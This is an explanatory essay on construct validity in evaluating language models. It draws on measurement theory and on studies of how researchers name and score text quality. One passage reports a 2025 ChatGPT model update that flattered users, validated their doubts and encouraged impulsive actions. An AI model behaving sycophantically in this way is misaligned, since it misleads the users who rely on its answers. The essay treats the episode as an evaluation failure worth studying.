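# Construct validity in evaluating language models: from notions of quality to measurable constructs

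## What does it mean to measure the quality of generated text?

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. A construct is an attribute, such as intelligence or coherence, that people cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. The concept of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted tests for attributes such as personality but had no reliable standard to check the results against. People who build and use language models have the same difficulty because they want text that is "good", "helpful" or "coherent" but cannot measure those qualities directly.

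Suppose a company receives long complaints from its customers. A typical complaint runs to several pages and describes a wrong bill, three phone calls and a promise that an employee did not keep, with the customer's request somewhere near the end. The staff who must act on these complaints have no time to read them all in full, so the company plans to have a language model summarize them. It has two models to choose from. Both produce fluent summaries of every complaint, but the summaries differ. The company has to find out which model's summaries are "good".

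### Ways to put a number on text

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a request. The kind in use today, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is usually called a "large language model", or LLM. The same LLM can summarize, translate, answer questions and write computer code, which is partly why it is hard to say how good it is.

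To compare its two candidates, the company needs a metric, which is a rule or program that turns outputs into a number. One very common metric, exact match, gives an answer one point if it is identical to the stored correct answer and zero otherwise. This works for sums but not for summaries, because two people who summarize the same complaint well will choose different words. Some metrics for summaries therefore count how many words or phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote.

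A benchmark joins a metric to a fixed set of tasks, so that different models can take the same test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, which uses exact match to score answers to grade-school mathematics word problems. The score stands for "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Anyone can check whether a model got a problem right, but multi-step reasoning is a construct that we have to infer from its answers. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a benchmark to an educational test, in which an examiner adds up marks on particular questions and people take the total to indicate ability on questions that weren't on the test.

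In a human evaluation, people rate each output or pick the better of two. The term covers many different practices. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 practitioners, defined as anyone who researches, develops, deploys or evaluates systems that generate text. The interviewees' human evaluations included ratings from paid crowdworkers, expert assessments, clicks and feedback from users, and developers or their colleagues reading through samples. These methods could easily give different results for complaint summaries. A crowdworker can tell whether a summary reads well, but only somebody who handles complaints would probably know which detail decides a case.

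Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. They may give it a rubric, which defines the score levels and what a response must contain to reach each one. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says evaluators should check an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate scoring puts evaluators under pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily, so they may end up measuring a proxy for what they cared about.

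The company could use any of these methods, and every one of them would hand it a number for each model.

### From the goal to the score

How useful the number is depends on how it relates to the company's reason for wanting summaries. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between a practitioner's goal for a system, the quality criteria that reflect that goal, and the way the practitioner measures those criteria. A quality criterion is a named way in which text can be better or worse. The company's goal is for staff to resolve complaints. The criterion might be that a summary is complete and correct, and the measurement might be a staff member's rating from one to five or a score from an LLM judge.

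The criteria may not fully capture the goal. A summary can include every point in the complaint correctly and still be of little help because it is a page and a half long and mentions the refund request only in the last line. The company could then measure completeness and correctness perfectly and still pick the wrong model, because its criteria left out something its staff needed.

A measurement can fail to capture the criterion it is meant to measure. Suppose a company asks raters whether summaries of customer complaints are complete but, to save time, doesn't show them the original complaints. The raters can then judge only whether a summary looks complete. A smooth paragraph that omits the customer's deadline will get full marks, and the company will record that score as a measure of completeness.

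Some practitioners skip the middle of the chain. When Zhou and colleagues asked about the important criteria for a system, one interviewee replied that the text generator had to be good, and that the team had made sure its perplexity matched the state of the art. Perplexity is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to a sample of text, and it is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Low perplexity may go with good text for that team's purposes, but nobody can check until the team says what "good" means apart from perplexity. The choice of measurement also matters in practice, because automatic metrics and human evaluation can give completely opposite results, as another interviewee warned.

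Instead of judging summaries against criteria, the company could count how many complaints the staff resolve with each model, and it probably should at some point. But it would first have to put both models into daily use and wait, and the count would also depend on staffing, the refund policy and how difficult that month's complaints were. Scoring summaries is quicker and cheaper. Because the score is a substitute for the outcome, the company needs a reason to believe that higher scores go with more resolved complaints.

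### Why quality is a construct and length is not

If two people disagree about how many words a summary has, they can count again. They have to agree on small details first, such as whether "follow-up" is one word or two, but then there is only one correct count.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, make the same point about a person's height. Even to measure height, somebody has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is relevant for a person who uses a wheelchair. So requiring such choices does not make something a construct. Jacobs and Wallach contrast height with socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, which can't be measured directly. Researchers infer it from indicators such as income, wealth, education, and occupation, and each way of combining these rests on assumptions about how they relate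 to status. If a researcher uses income alone, an artist with a large fortune and a small income is rated as having low status.

The completeness of a summary is like status in this respect, because someone must first decide which points in the complaint mattered. The three phone calls may be irrelevant to the person who corrects the bill and essential to the person who investigates how the call centre treats customers. They could read the same summary, agree on every word in it, and still disagree about whether it is complete, and counting again would not settle the disagreement. "Good" is even harder to measure because it combines completeness with correctness, clarity, tone and whatever else a reader values.

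Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the concepts people want to measure when evaluating generative AI are typically abstract and can be measured only indirectly, and that people may dispute what a concept means across uses, cultures and languages. Social scientists have worked under these conditions for more than fifty years, with concepts such as democracy and ideology.

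### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach quote a question for each of the two demands on any measurement: "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity.

Suppose the company scores each summary by counting its words. This metric is perfectly reliable, because the same summary gets the same score every time and on any computer. It is a valid measure of length but a bad measure of quality, since repeating the closing sentence raises the score without telling the reader anything new. Validity therefore belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, and calling a metric valid makes little sense without saying what it is valid for.

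Real cases are less clear-cut than this, which is what makes them dangerous. Among very short summaries the longer ones may well be more complete, so for a while the word count would seem to work. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that needs supporting argument, and not as a box to tick. (Theories differ on what the argument must contain.)

Reliability does not guarantee validity, but a serious lack of reliability undermines it. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Sometimes, however, a score changes because the quality being measured has changed. If the company scores a fresh batch of summaries a month later and gets a different result,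 its measurement may be unreliable, or the supplier may have updated the model.

The two demands correspond to two kinds of error. In measurement theory, measurement error is the difference between the observed score and the true score, which is the score that a perfect measurement of the construct would give.

Random error is the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. A tired rater gives a three where she would have given a four in the morning. An LLM judge gives the same summary a different score on a second run. The test happens to include a few unusually simple complaints. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask how much of the difference is real and how much is noise when one model scores 0.39 on some metric and another scores 0.42. Random errors cancel out over many repetitions, so the remedy is to use more complaints, more raters or repeated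 runs.

Systematic error shifts measurements in the same direction each time. Xiao and colleagues describe a language exam whose scoring rubric rewards specialized knowledge of some subject, so candidates without that knowledge lose marks every time, however good their language. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging over even a million profiles would not remove the exaggeration.

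For the company the difference works out like this. Suppose that the two models' summaries are in truth equally good, but that the second model writes longer ones and the raters, without noticing, give about half a point extra for length. With 20 complaints, random error may hide the gap or even put the first model ahead. With 2,000 complaints the noise has nearly all averaged out, and the second model leads by a steady half point. The company has spent a hundred times the effort and is now very confident of something false. (If the raters were half a point too generous to *both* models, the comparison would survive. What does the damage here is an error that affects one model more than the other.)

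Such errors have done harm. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that helps US healthcare providers choose patients for programs of extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a proxy for need. But Black patients had had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. The result would have been the same even if the cost records were completely accurate.

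### What depends on the scores

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. It began rolling the update back within days and called the launch the wrong decision. The results may have accurately measured what users liked in the short run, but OpenAI had read them as evidence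 that the model was better for its users.

Scores also shape models. During one stage of training, OpenAI rates a model's responses and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to these ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes rather than to the clicks alone, but it noted that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. Training a model on a score builds any systematic error in the score into the model's behavior.

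Buyers also rely on scores. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal agencies that seek to buy an LLM to request summary documents about it, which often include benchmark scores. An agency that wants more detail may ask for scores on the model's bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. The memo suggests asking vendors for the methodology behind their bias tests, but it does not mention asking for evidence that a "helpfulness" score measures helpfulness.

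Researchers and governments use scores to decide what to believe about AI. Bean and colleagues warn that weak links between tasks and the phenomena they stand for lead to poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and policy without robust evidence. Consistent practices to support the validity of AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge" in January 2026, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards agency. Under the International Network's July guidance, evaluators should define their construct precisely and in advance and justify their choice of tasks and metrics, but the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. In August, NIST published a draft framework for organizations that want to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments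 on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The company with the complaints is one of those organizations. It can get a score for each of its two models by tomorrow. What evidence would justify reading the higher score as a sign of better summaries, and how much such evidence exists for human ratings, LLM judges and benchmarks?

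## What does measurement theory require of a valid score?

The psychologist Truman Kelley wrote in 1927 that a test is valid if it measures what it purports to measure. Most people who use tests would still define validity this way, but the definition doesn't help the company choose between two scores for its complaint summaries. Test theorists have since tried to work out what justifies a claim of validity. They still disagree, so an evaluator who follows one theorist will collect different evidence from an evaluator who follows another.

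### Tests without a criterion

The oldest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, a result the tester already accepts as showing what matters. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes two ways to do this. In a predictive validity study, the tester collects the criterion after the test. For example, the company could score its summaries today and check in a month whether staff resolved complaints sooner when the summaries scored higher. In a concurrent validity study, the tester collects the scores and the criterion at about the same time, often hoping to replace an expensive measure with a cheap one. An example is comparing an LLM judge's scores with a panel of editors' ratings of the same summaries.

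To establish content validity, the tester defines the whole range of material that the test is about and samples from it systematically, without needing any outside result. A test of complaint summaries, for example, would include billing disputes, late deliveries and cancelled contracts in sensible proportions. Face validity is weaker still. It means only that a test looks to people as if it measures the right thing. A rubric headed "coherence" has face validity even if the raters never read the criteria under the heading. A good instrument may also lack face validity; Cronbach and Meehl point out that a column of mercury has none as a measure of heat.

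All of this fails when nobody has a trustworthy criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test drawing are "compulsively rigid", and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient counts no dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him rigid. Asked why, the psychiatrist says the man was rather easy-going but did lean over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good or as bad a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so calling the ratings "the criterion" does not make them better than the test.

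An editor's rating and an automatic metric each capture only part of what people mean by coherence. The editor may mark a summary down for one unclear "they", while the metric gives it a low score because consecutive sentences share too few words. Proving that the editor is right would require a better criterion, and then a still better one to check that. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for such cases, where no criterion or defined range of content adequately captures the quality.

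A poor criterion can still be a starting point for validating a better measure. People first judged temperature by touch, and they took the thermometer seriously because its readings agreed with what they felt. Later, different observers got the same readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point on the scale, and eventually a theory explained why mercury expands. People now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree. Evaluators might similarly come to trust an LLM judge over the human raters whose agreement first led them to adopt it, but they would also need the kinds of evidence that later supported the thermometer.

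### The nomological network

What replaces the criterion is a theory, possibly a very modest one. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from the statements that connect it to other things. They call the whole set of statements a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Some of the statements may link constructs only to each other, but others have to link them to things that people can observe. For the coherence of a text, a small network might contain these:

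- Putting the sentences of a text in random order makes it less coherent.
- Replacing people's names with ambiguous pronouns makes it less coherent.
- Readers who know little about the subject answer more questions correctly after reading a more coherent text.
- Background knowledge makes up for some lack of coherence, so the effect on answers is smaller among experts.
- A text can be coherent and false.

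None of these statements defines coherence or names a criterion, but the network yields predictions once somebody proposes a new metric, M, as a measure of coherence. M should fall when someone shuffles the sentences. It should correlate with how well novices answer comprehension questions, and less strongly with how well experts do. It should stay the same when someone changes the disputed bill from $80 to $90.

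Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a made-up test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no tendency to rise or fall together.) That alone does not show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, since it might measure academic ambition. In further results, the test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A test of ambition should have shown some correlation with these last measures, so that explanation becomes difficult to maintain.

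The correlation with the existing scale is evidence of convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same construct agree. The lack of correlation with vocational aims is evidence of discriminant validity, which means that a measure is distinct from measures of other constructs. An evaluator would want M to agree with editors' coherence ratings and have little relation to factual correctness.

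Such correlations can put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. Cronbach and Meehl take a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, the two correlations together suggest that creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. Similarly, if a "helpfulness" score correlates at 0.40 with length, the 16% counts as irrelevant only if the evaluator defines helpfulness as independent of length.

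Suppose someone shuffles the sentences of 100 summaries and M's scores hardly change. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction. M may not measure coherence. The network may be wrong, because a summary that lists separate grievances might read equally well in any order. Or the experiment may have been flawed, for instance because most of the summaries had only two sentences. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the evaluator has to consider other evidence. Years of varied evidence that shuffling ruins texts would count against M, but if M had already passed twenty different checks, the assumption about shuffling would be more doubtful. Whichever part the evaluator revises, the revision needs to be tested on new data, because an assumption adjusted to fit one set of results will fit that set.

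According to Cronbach and Meehl, a developer may keep a promising test after negative evidence and go back to work on the theory, but users should not rely on the test until it has been reconciled with the construct. A team that both builds and uses a metric can easily lose track of which role it is in.

Validation also doesn't carry over between people who mean different things by the same word. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. The same problem can arise when two teams evaluate "helpfulness" but one means doing what the user asked and the other means serving the user's longer-term interests.

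The scheme's main weakness is that few constructs have much of a nomological network. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology worked with crude, half-explicit formulations. In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom, a critic discussed below, wrote that "nomological sketchwork" was a more accurate name for what psychologists had. The five statements about coherence are also a sketch, and a test of M can be no more precise than they are.

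### Messick's single validity

The traditional scheme treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate and interchangeable, so testers could present whichever was easiest to show. Samuel Messick rejected this. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates a theory he had set out at length in 1989, in which construct validity is the only kind of validity and every kind of evidence bears on it. In this theory, validity is a property of the interpretations and actions people base on a score, not of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had already said that one validates only a principle for making inferences, but Messick drew out the consequences more fully.

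Messick's definition of a score covers generated text, including summaries, although Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes of people. Messick uses "score" for any way of summarizing regularities in performance, including ratings and judgments, and he explicitly allows scores for objects, such as the quality of artistic products.

Messick sees two main threats to validity, and a single test can suffer from both. Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct. For example, a helpfulness test made up of single questions doesn't measure whether a model can handle a follow-up. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct, and it can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that is so hard to read that poor readers fail it. Similarly,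 a model might work out a sum correctly but lose the mark for writing "forty-two" instead of "42". Irrelevant easiness arises when, for example, some people taking a reading test already know the passage.

Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Messick notes that skill at communicating mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a proper part of "mathematical power" as American mathematics teachers defined it. Similarly, a charming tone contaminates a score for correctness but may be a legitimate part of a score for customer service.

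Messick divides the evidence into six aspects. He means them as a check that an evaluator has missed nothing important, so they overlap with the kinds of evidence above. The last column applies them to a coherence score for complaint summaries.

| Aspect | What the evaluator examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks are relevant and cover all the important parts of the construct | Do the test cases include long, tangled stories as well as simple billing errors? |
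| Substantive | Whether the processes that the theory assumes really take place during the task | Do raters follow the links between sentences, or do they react to polished wording? |
| Structural | Whether the scoring combines the parts in the way that the construct does | Can clear pronouns make up for events in the wrong order, as a simple average implies? |
| Generalizability | Whether the score keeps its meaning across tasks, groups, settings, occasions and raters | Does a 4 mean the same for complaints about insurance as for complaints about parcels? |
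| External | Whether the score relates to other measures and behavior as the theory predicts | Do readers understand higher-scoring summaries better? |
| Consequential | What values the interpretation carries, and what happens when people use the score | Which customers gain or lose if the company picks its model by this score? |

An evaluator may have to do without some of this evidence, and Messick allows it as long as the rest makes a compelling case.

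Consequential evidence concerns the effects of interpreting and using a score. Under Messick's rule, bad effects count against the validity of that use only when they come from one of the two threats. Suppose that the company picks its model by a "clarity" score, and customers who write in plain or broken English then get worse summaries. If the test complaints all came from fluent writers, the test underrepresented the construct, and the harm is evidence of that. If instead the summaries are so good that the company lays off half of its complaints staff, the score may be entirely valid, and Messick would call the layoffs a problem of social policy.

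### Validation as an argument

A small evaluation cannot study all six aspects. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) observed that the literature gave much more guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence than on which kind to collect in a particular case. He proposed working from the interpretation. The evaluator writes down each inference that leads from the observed performance to the conclusion or decision, then looks for evidence that each one holds. Kane usually lists four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

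Suppose the company has both models summarize the same 200 complaints. An LLM judge lists the points in each complaint and calculates what share of them the summary mentions. The average share is 0.39 for model A and 0.42 for model B, so someone concludes that the company should deploy model B.

Scoring is the inference from the summaries to those numbers. It assumes that the judge's rule is sensible and that the judge applied it correctly and in the same way to both models. The company can have a person check a sample of the judge's lists and can run the judge a second time. If model B's smooth style leads the judge to credit it with points it only hints at, the 0.42 is wrong before the company does any statistical analysis.

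Generalization extends the result from these 200 complaints to all the complaints of the same kind that the company might have used. The evidence for this step is partly arithmetic. Suppose the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 0.20 across complaints. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.20/√200, or about 0.014, and the 95% confidence interval around the gap of 0.03 runs from roughly 0.002 to 0.058, which just excludes zero. With 50 complaints, the interval would run from about −0.025 to 0.085, and model A might well be the better one. The calculation also assumes that the 200 complaints are a fair sample. If they all date from the week of a billing failure, the interval applies only to complaints about billing failures.

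Extrapolation is the inference from an expected score on the judge's measure to performance outside the test, in this case when staff read a summary and act on it. A higher score might not carry over if Model B's summaries mention more points on average but leave out the deadline more often. Adding more complaints to the test won't support this inference. The company could instead give staff summaries from each model, without saying which is which, and measure how often they identify what the customer wants and how long they take.

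The company's decision then also depends on factors that no summary score includes, such as the price of each model and the harm a serious mistake would do. The company also has to ask whether either model is good enough. A score of 0.42 means that B's summaries leave out more than half of the points. Most of those points may be trivial, but if they aren't, the evidence that B beats A is not a reason to deploy B.

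In a later statement of the approach, Kane judges an interpretation by whether its network of inferences is complete and coherent and whether each inference and assumption is plausible. An evaluator who claims less therefore needs less evidence. A company that says only that model B scored higher on these 200 complaints needs evidence only for the scoring.

Messick saw the value of this but worried that the argument might leave something out, and he found an example in Kane's own work. Kane had set out seven assumptions behind a test that placed students in remedial algebra or calculus. None explicitly covered how the test added up its marks, so strength in some algebra skills could hide weakness in others. The company's chain has the same omission. The judge's score gives one point each for the customer's refund request and the name of the person who answered the phone.

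### The causal account

Borsboom thinks that theorists of this school have answered the wrong question. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Borsboom's thesis, which argues the case at more length, separates validity, a property that a test has or lacks, from validation, the work of finding out whether the test has it. Borsboom therefore treats validity as the property being judged, while Messick defines it as the judgment.

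Part of his case is about existence. He cannot see how "this test measures attitudes to nuclear energy" and "attitudes do not exist" could both be true, yet a theory that asks only for a match between predicted and observed correlations doesn't rule it out. Correlation is also the wrong relation. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, and a bathroom scale still does not measure height. (A decent nomological network would catch this, because people who diet get lighter without getting shorter. But what it would be catching is the missing causal link, which is rather Borsboom's point.)

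He also objects to making validity a property of interpretations. He invented a "number test" whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130, and he interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. Excellent evidence supports that interpretation, so it is valid even though the test measures nothing. *The end of construct validity*, a later article by Borsboom and others, adds a historical case. Early chemists interpreted some of their results as measurements of phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning things. If validity is strength of evidence, those interpretations were valid at the time and became invalid when chemists rejected the theory, although phlogiston had never existed.

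Borsboom's objection to Messick is that the aims Messick wants to combine can conflict. Suppose a medical school selects students from several ethnic groups by IQ score. If the test measures intelligence equally well in every group, the same score will generally predict different job performance in different groups. To pick the best future doctors, the school would have to set a different cut-off for each group, which applicants would think unfair. A single cut-off would be fairer but would pick worse doctors. The school could switch to a test that predicts equally well for every group, but that test would measure intelligence unequally. In Borsboom's view, the school faces a moral dilemma, and these aims can't be added together into an overall validity.

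Defenders of the older view can answer that the number test is less damaging than it looks, because a person can accept that "these numbers measure nothing" is a well-supported statement and still decline to use the test for anything. Borsboom expects the reply that Messick only had in mind claims that a test measures some attribute. He answers that such a claim is beyond question only when it is true, so calling it valid adds nothing to calling it true. He may be right about the words, but a seventeenth-century chemist had only evidence to go on, and the company is in the same position. Borsboom himself says that the claim that a test is valid is difficult to prove or refute.

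The bigger difficulty is that Borsboom's definition is easy to satisfy. He accepts that a verbal IQ test is also valid for measuring dyslexia, since dyslexia affects the scores, and that a biased test can be valid. By that standard, a helpfulness score that changes a little with helpfulness and a lot with length is a valid measure of both. Borsboom leaves how *well* a test measures something to other concepts, such as reliability and bias. This is tidy, but a company comparing two models whose scores differ by three hundredths mostly needs to know how well the score measures helpfulness. Treating construct validity as a matter of degree, as this discussion has done from the start, keeps that question part of validity.

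The causal account is more useful as advice about research. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to validate a score by studying how the attribute affects it, instead of collecting correlations with other attributes. For the metric M, that means changing a text's coherence while holding everything else constant, and tracing how the change affects the score.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

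Borsboom thinks social consequences are important but would exclude them from validity. Others can separate the two without accepting his views on causation. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it, which require different methods. Messick had already answered critics who said that values overburdened the concept. He wrote that values were always part of it and that his theory only makes them explicit. For example, calling a score "competence" or "intelligence" already implies that more of it is good.

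Shepard (2016) also resists a narrower, technical definition of validity, because people always design tests for some purpose and should validate them for particular uses. But she thinks Messick made a mistake in presenting a four-cell matrix with evidence and consequences as rows and interpretation and use as columns, because readers took it to separate things that belong together. American testing standards tie validity to use. The 2014 edition of the *Standards*, published jointly by three professional associations, refers to support for interpreting scores for their proposed uses. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, ranks it among the most authoritative sources in the field.

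The sycophantic GPT-4o update illustrates how Cizek and Messick differ. On Cizek's division, the A/B test could be a valid measure of what users liked, and the mistake was using it to justify a release. Messick would also object to interpreting the test as a measure of whether the model was better for its users, because it left out a large part of that construct, and the later harm was evidence of the gap. Both would have wanted someone to check for sycophancy before the launch, but they disagree about whether the score could be called valid without that check. The disagreement matters mostly because people who have to show validity will collect the evidence their definition of it requires, and may leave the rest to someone else.

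### Four demands on a "helpfulness" score

Suppose a vendor offers a government agency a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and reports that the chatbot scores 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness.

Following Cronbach and Meehl, the agency would ask what the vendor means by helpfulness and what testable predictions follow from that meaning. For example, answers that leave out a required form should score lower, people who get higher-scoring answers should complete their applications more often, and flattery should not affect the score. If a few predictions this varied held up, they would be stronger evidence of validity than a dozen comparisons with other helpfulness scores.

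Messick would want all of that, and would also want the agency to check the range of questions behind the 8.1, including whether any came from people who write poor English or who asked about the wrong benefit. The agency would also have to find out what raises the score without helping anyone, and who would be worse off if it bought chatbots this way.

Kane would begin with what the agency plans to do. The vendor may have excellent evidence that 8.1 reflects helpfulness in general conversation, but that evidence wouldn't show that the chatbot is helpful with questions about housing benefit. The agency needs a trial with its own questions and an understanding of how a wrong answer could harm a claimant. If it only wants to choose five chatbots to try, it needs much less evidence.

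On Borsboom's account, the agency has to ask whether answers really differ in an attribute called helpfulness, and whether those differences cause differences in the score. An experimenter could remove the one step the claimant needs from a good answer, keep the length and tone the same, and see whether the score drops. But "helpfulness" might be only a name for a weighted sum of correctness, clarity and politeness. Borsboom would then say that the vendor had constructed an index rather than measured helpfulness, and that the agency should ask about the validity of the three parts.

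## What do practitioners mean by quality, and what do they measure?

Cronbach and Meehl, Messick, Kane and Borsboom disagree about much, but all of them would need to know what the vendor meant by helpfulness before they could assess its score of 8.1. People who evaluate generated text often report scores without explaining what they mean by the quality they scored. The evidence comes from reviews of published papers and from interviews and surveys, and covers researchers much better than companies.

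### One name, many meanings

Natural language generation (NLG) is the study of programs that write text. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined what NLG researchers had asked people to judge. It reviewed all 578 papers from the field's main specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 with a human evaluation. Most of these assessed several qualities, for a total of 478 separate evaluations.

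The researchers had used 204 names for these qualities. Howcroft and colleagues compared the definitions and the questions put to raters, grouped the evaluations that seemed to assess the same thing, and ended up with 71 criteria. If the surplus names had all been synonyms, a glossary would have solved the problem. But a single name often covered several different things:

| Name that authors used | Number of meanings | Some of the things they measured under it |
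|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | Grammaticality; readability; whether a person could have written the text |
| Readability | 10 | Fluency; usefulness for a task; overall quality |
| Coherence | 8 | Whether the content is in a sensible order; whether it suits the situation; fluency and grammaticality together |
| Naturalness | 6 | Clarity; whether a person could have written the text |
| Usability | 4 | Clarity; usefulness for a task; user satisfaction |

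The table also shows that authors sometimes used different terms for the same quality. "Naturalness", "usability" and "clarity" could all mean how easily a reader takes in the meaning. Conversely, one term can have different meanings. Suppose the company with the complaints reads two papers, and model A wins on fluency in one while model B wins in the other. The results may not conflict, because one team may have asked about grammar and the other about whether the text sounded human.

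Readers often can't tell what an evaluation measured. Howcroft and colleagues found no definition of the criterion in 279 of 478 evaluations (58%) and no record of the question put to raters in 311 (65%). In 98 cases, researchers hadn't even named the criterion. Some of the recorded questions covered several things at once, along the lines of "how grammatical and readable is this text?" Raters who find a text grammatical but hard to read have to choose which half to answer, and they may choose differently.

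The figure of 71 is a reconstruction, and it is uncertain. When Howcroft and colleagues tested whether their annotators assigned the same criteria to the same papers, agreement never rose above 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They revised their guidelines again before the final round, but another team might still have arrived at 60 criteria or 90. The poor agreement also supports their main point, since nine specialists who spent nearly half an hour on each paper had trouble agreeing on what its authors had measured.

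Later reviews suggest that researchers still use the same names for different criteria. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) warns that such differences make it hard to compare systems or to tell whether a new one improves on the last. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024), which covers systems that turn data into prose, again found considerable variation in what researchers meant by their criteria.

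### What practitioners wanted in 2022

A review of papers can cover only what authors wrote down, so Zhou and colleagues asked practitioners directly. They conducted 18 interviews with people from 12 organizations, asking separately about goals, criteria and measurements. They then built a survey around the themes that came up, and 61 practitioners completed it.

The sample leans heavily towards research, with 41 of the 61 respondents working at least partly in academia. Zhou and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media followers, whom they asked to pass the invitation on. Both studies were in English only, and most participants lived in the Global North. The percentages therefore describe the habits of a particular research community shortly before ChatGPT's release, and small differences between percentages mean little.

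Asked for their most important criteria, 77% of respondents chose correctness, 49% usability, 47% coherence and 44% fluency. Usability divided the groups, with 60% of non-academics choosing it and 38% of academics. This may have a simple explanation, which is that measuring usability takes users. Only 12% of the academics regularly evaluated systems with users in real deployments, against 46% of the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may favor correctness, coherence and fluency because these look like properties of the text alone and therefore seem easier to measure. (After fifteen meanings of "fluency", it is safer to say that 44% of respondents chose the *word*.)

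The interviewees often treated different criteria as the same. One had learned from linguists that fluency and grammaticality are clearly distinct, but said most people in the field didn't know that. For example, a summary can be grammatical in every sentence and still read like a list of unrelated facts, and a text in African American English can be fluent to its readers while breaking the rules of standard American English. An evaluator who judges grammar by those rules and treats grammar as fluency will wrongly mark the second text down for fluency.

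Some interviewees also confused a criterion with its metric. The clearest example is the practitioner mentioned earlier, who needed a text generator to be "good" and cited its perplexity as proof.

### What perplexity measures

To calculate perplexity, an evaluator takes a text, usually one that a person wrote, and looks up the probability that the model gave to each successive word. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which may be parts of words.) For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

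perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has four words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity is a precise measure of how well a model predicts a given sample of text, but the calculation doesn't use anything the model has written. The company could compute a perplexity for each of its two models using only summaries that its staff wrote last year.

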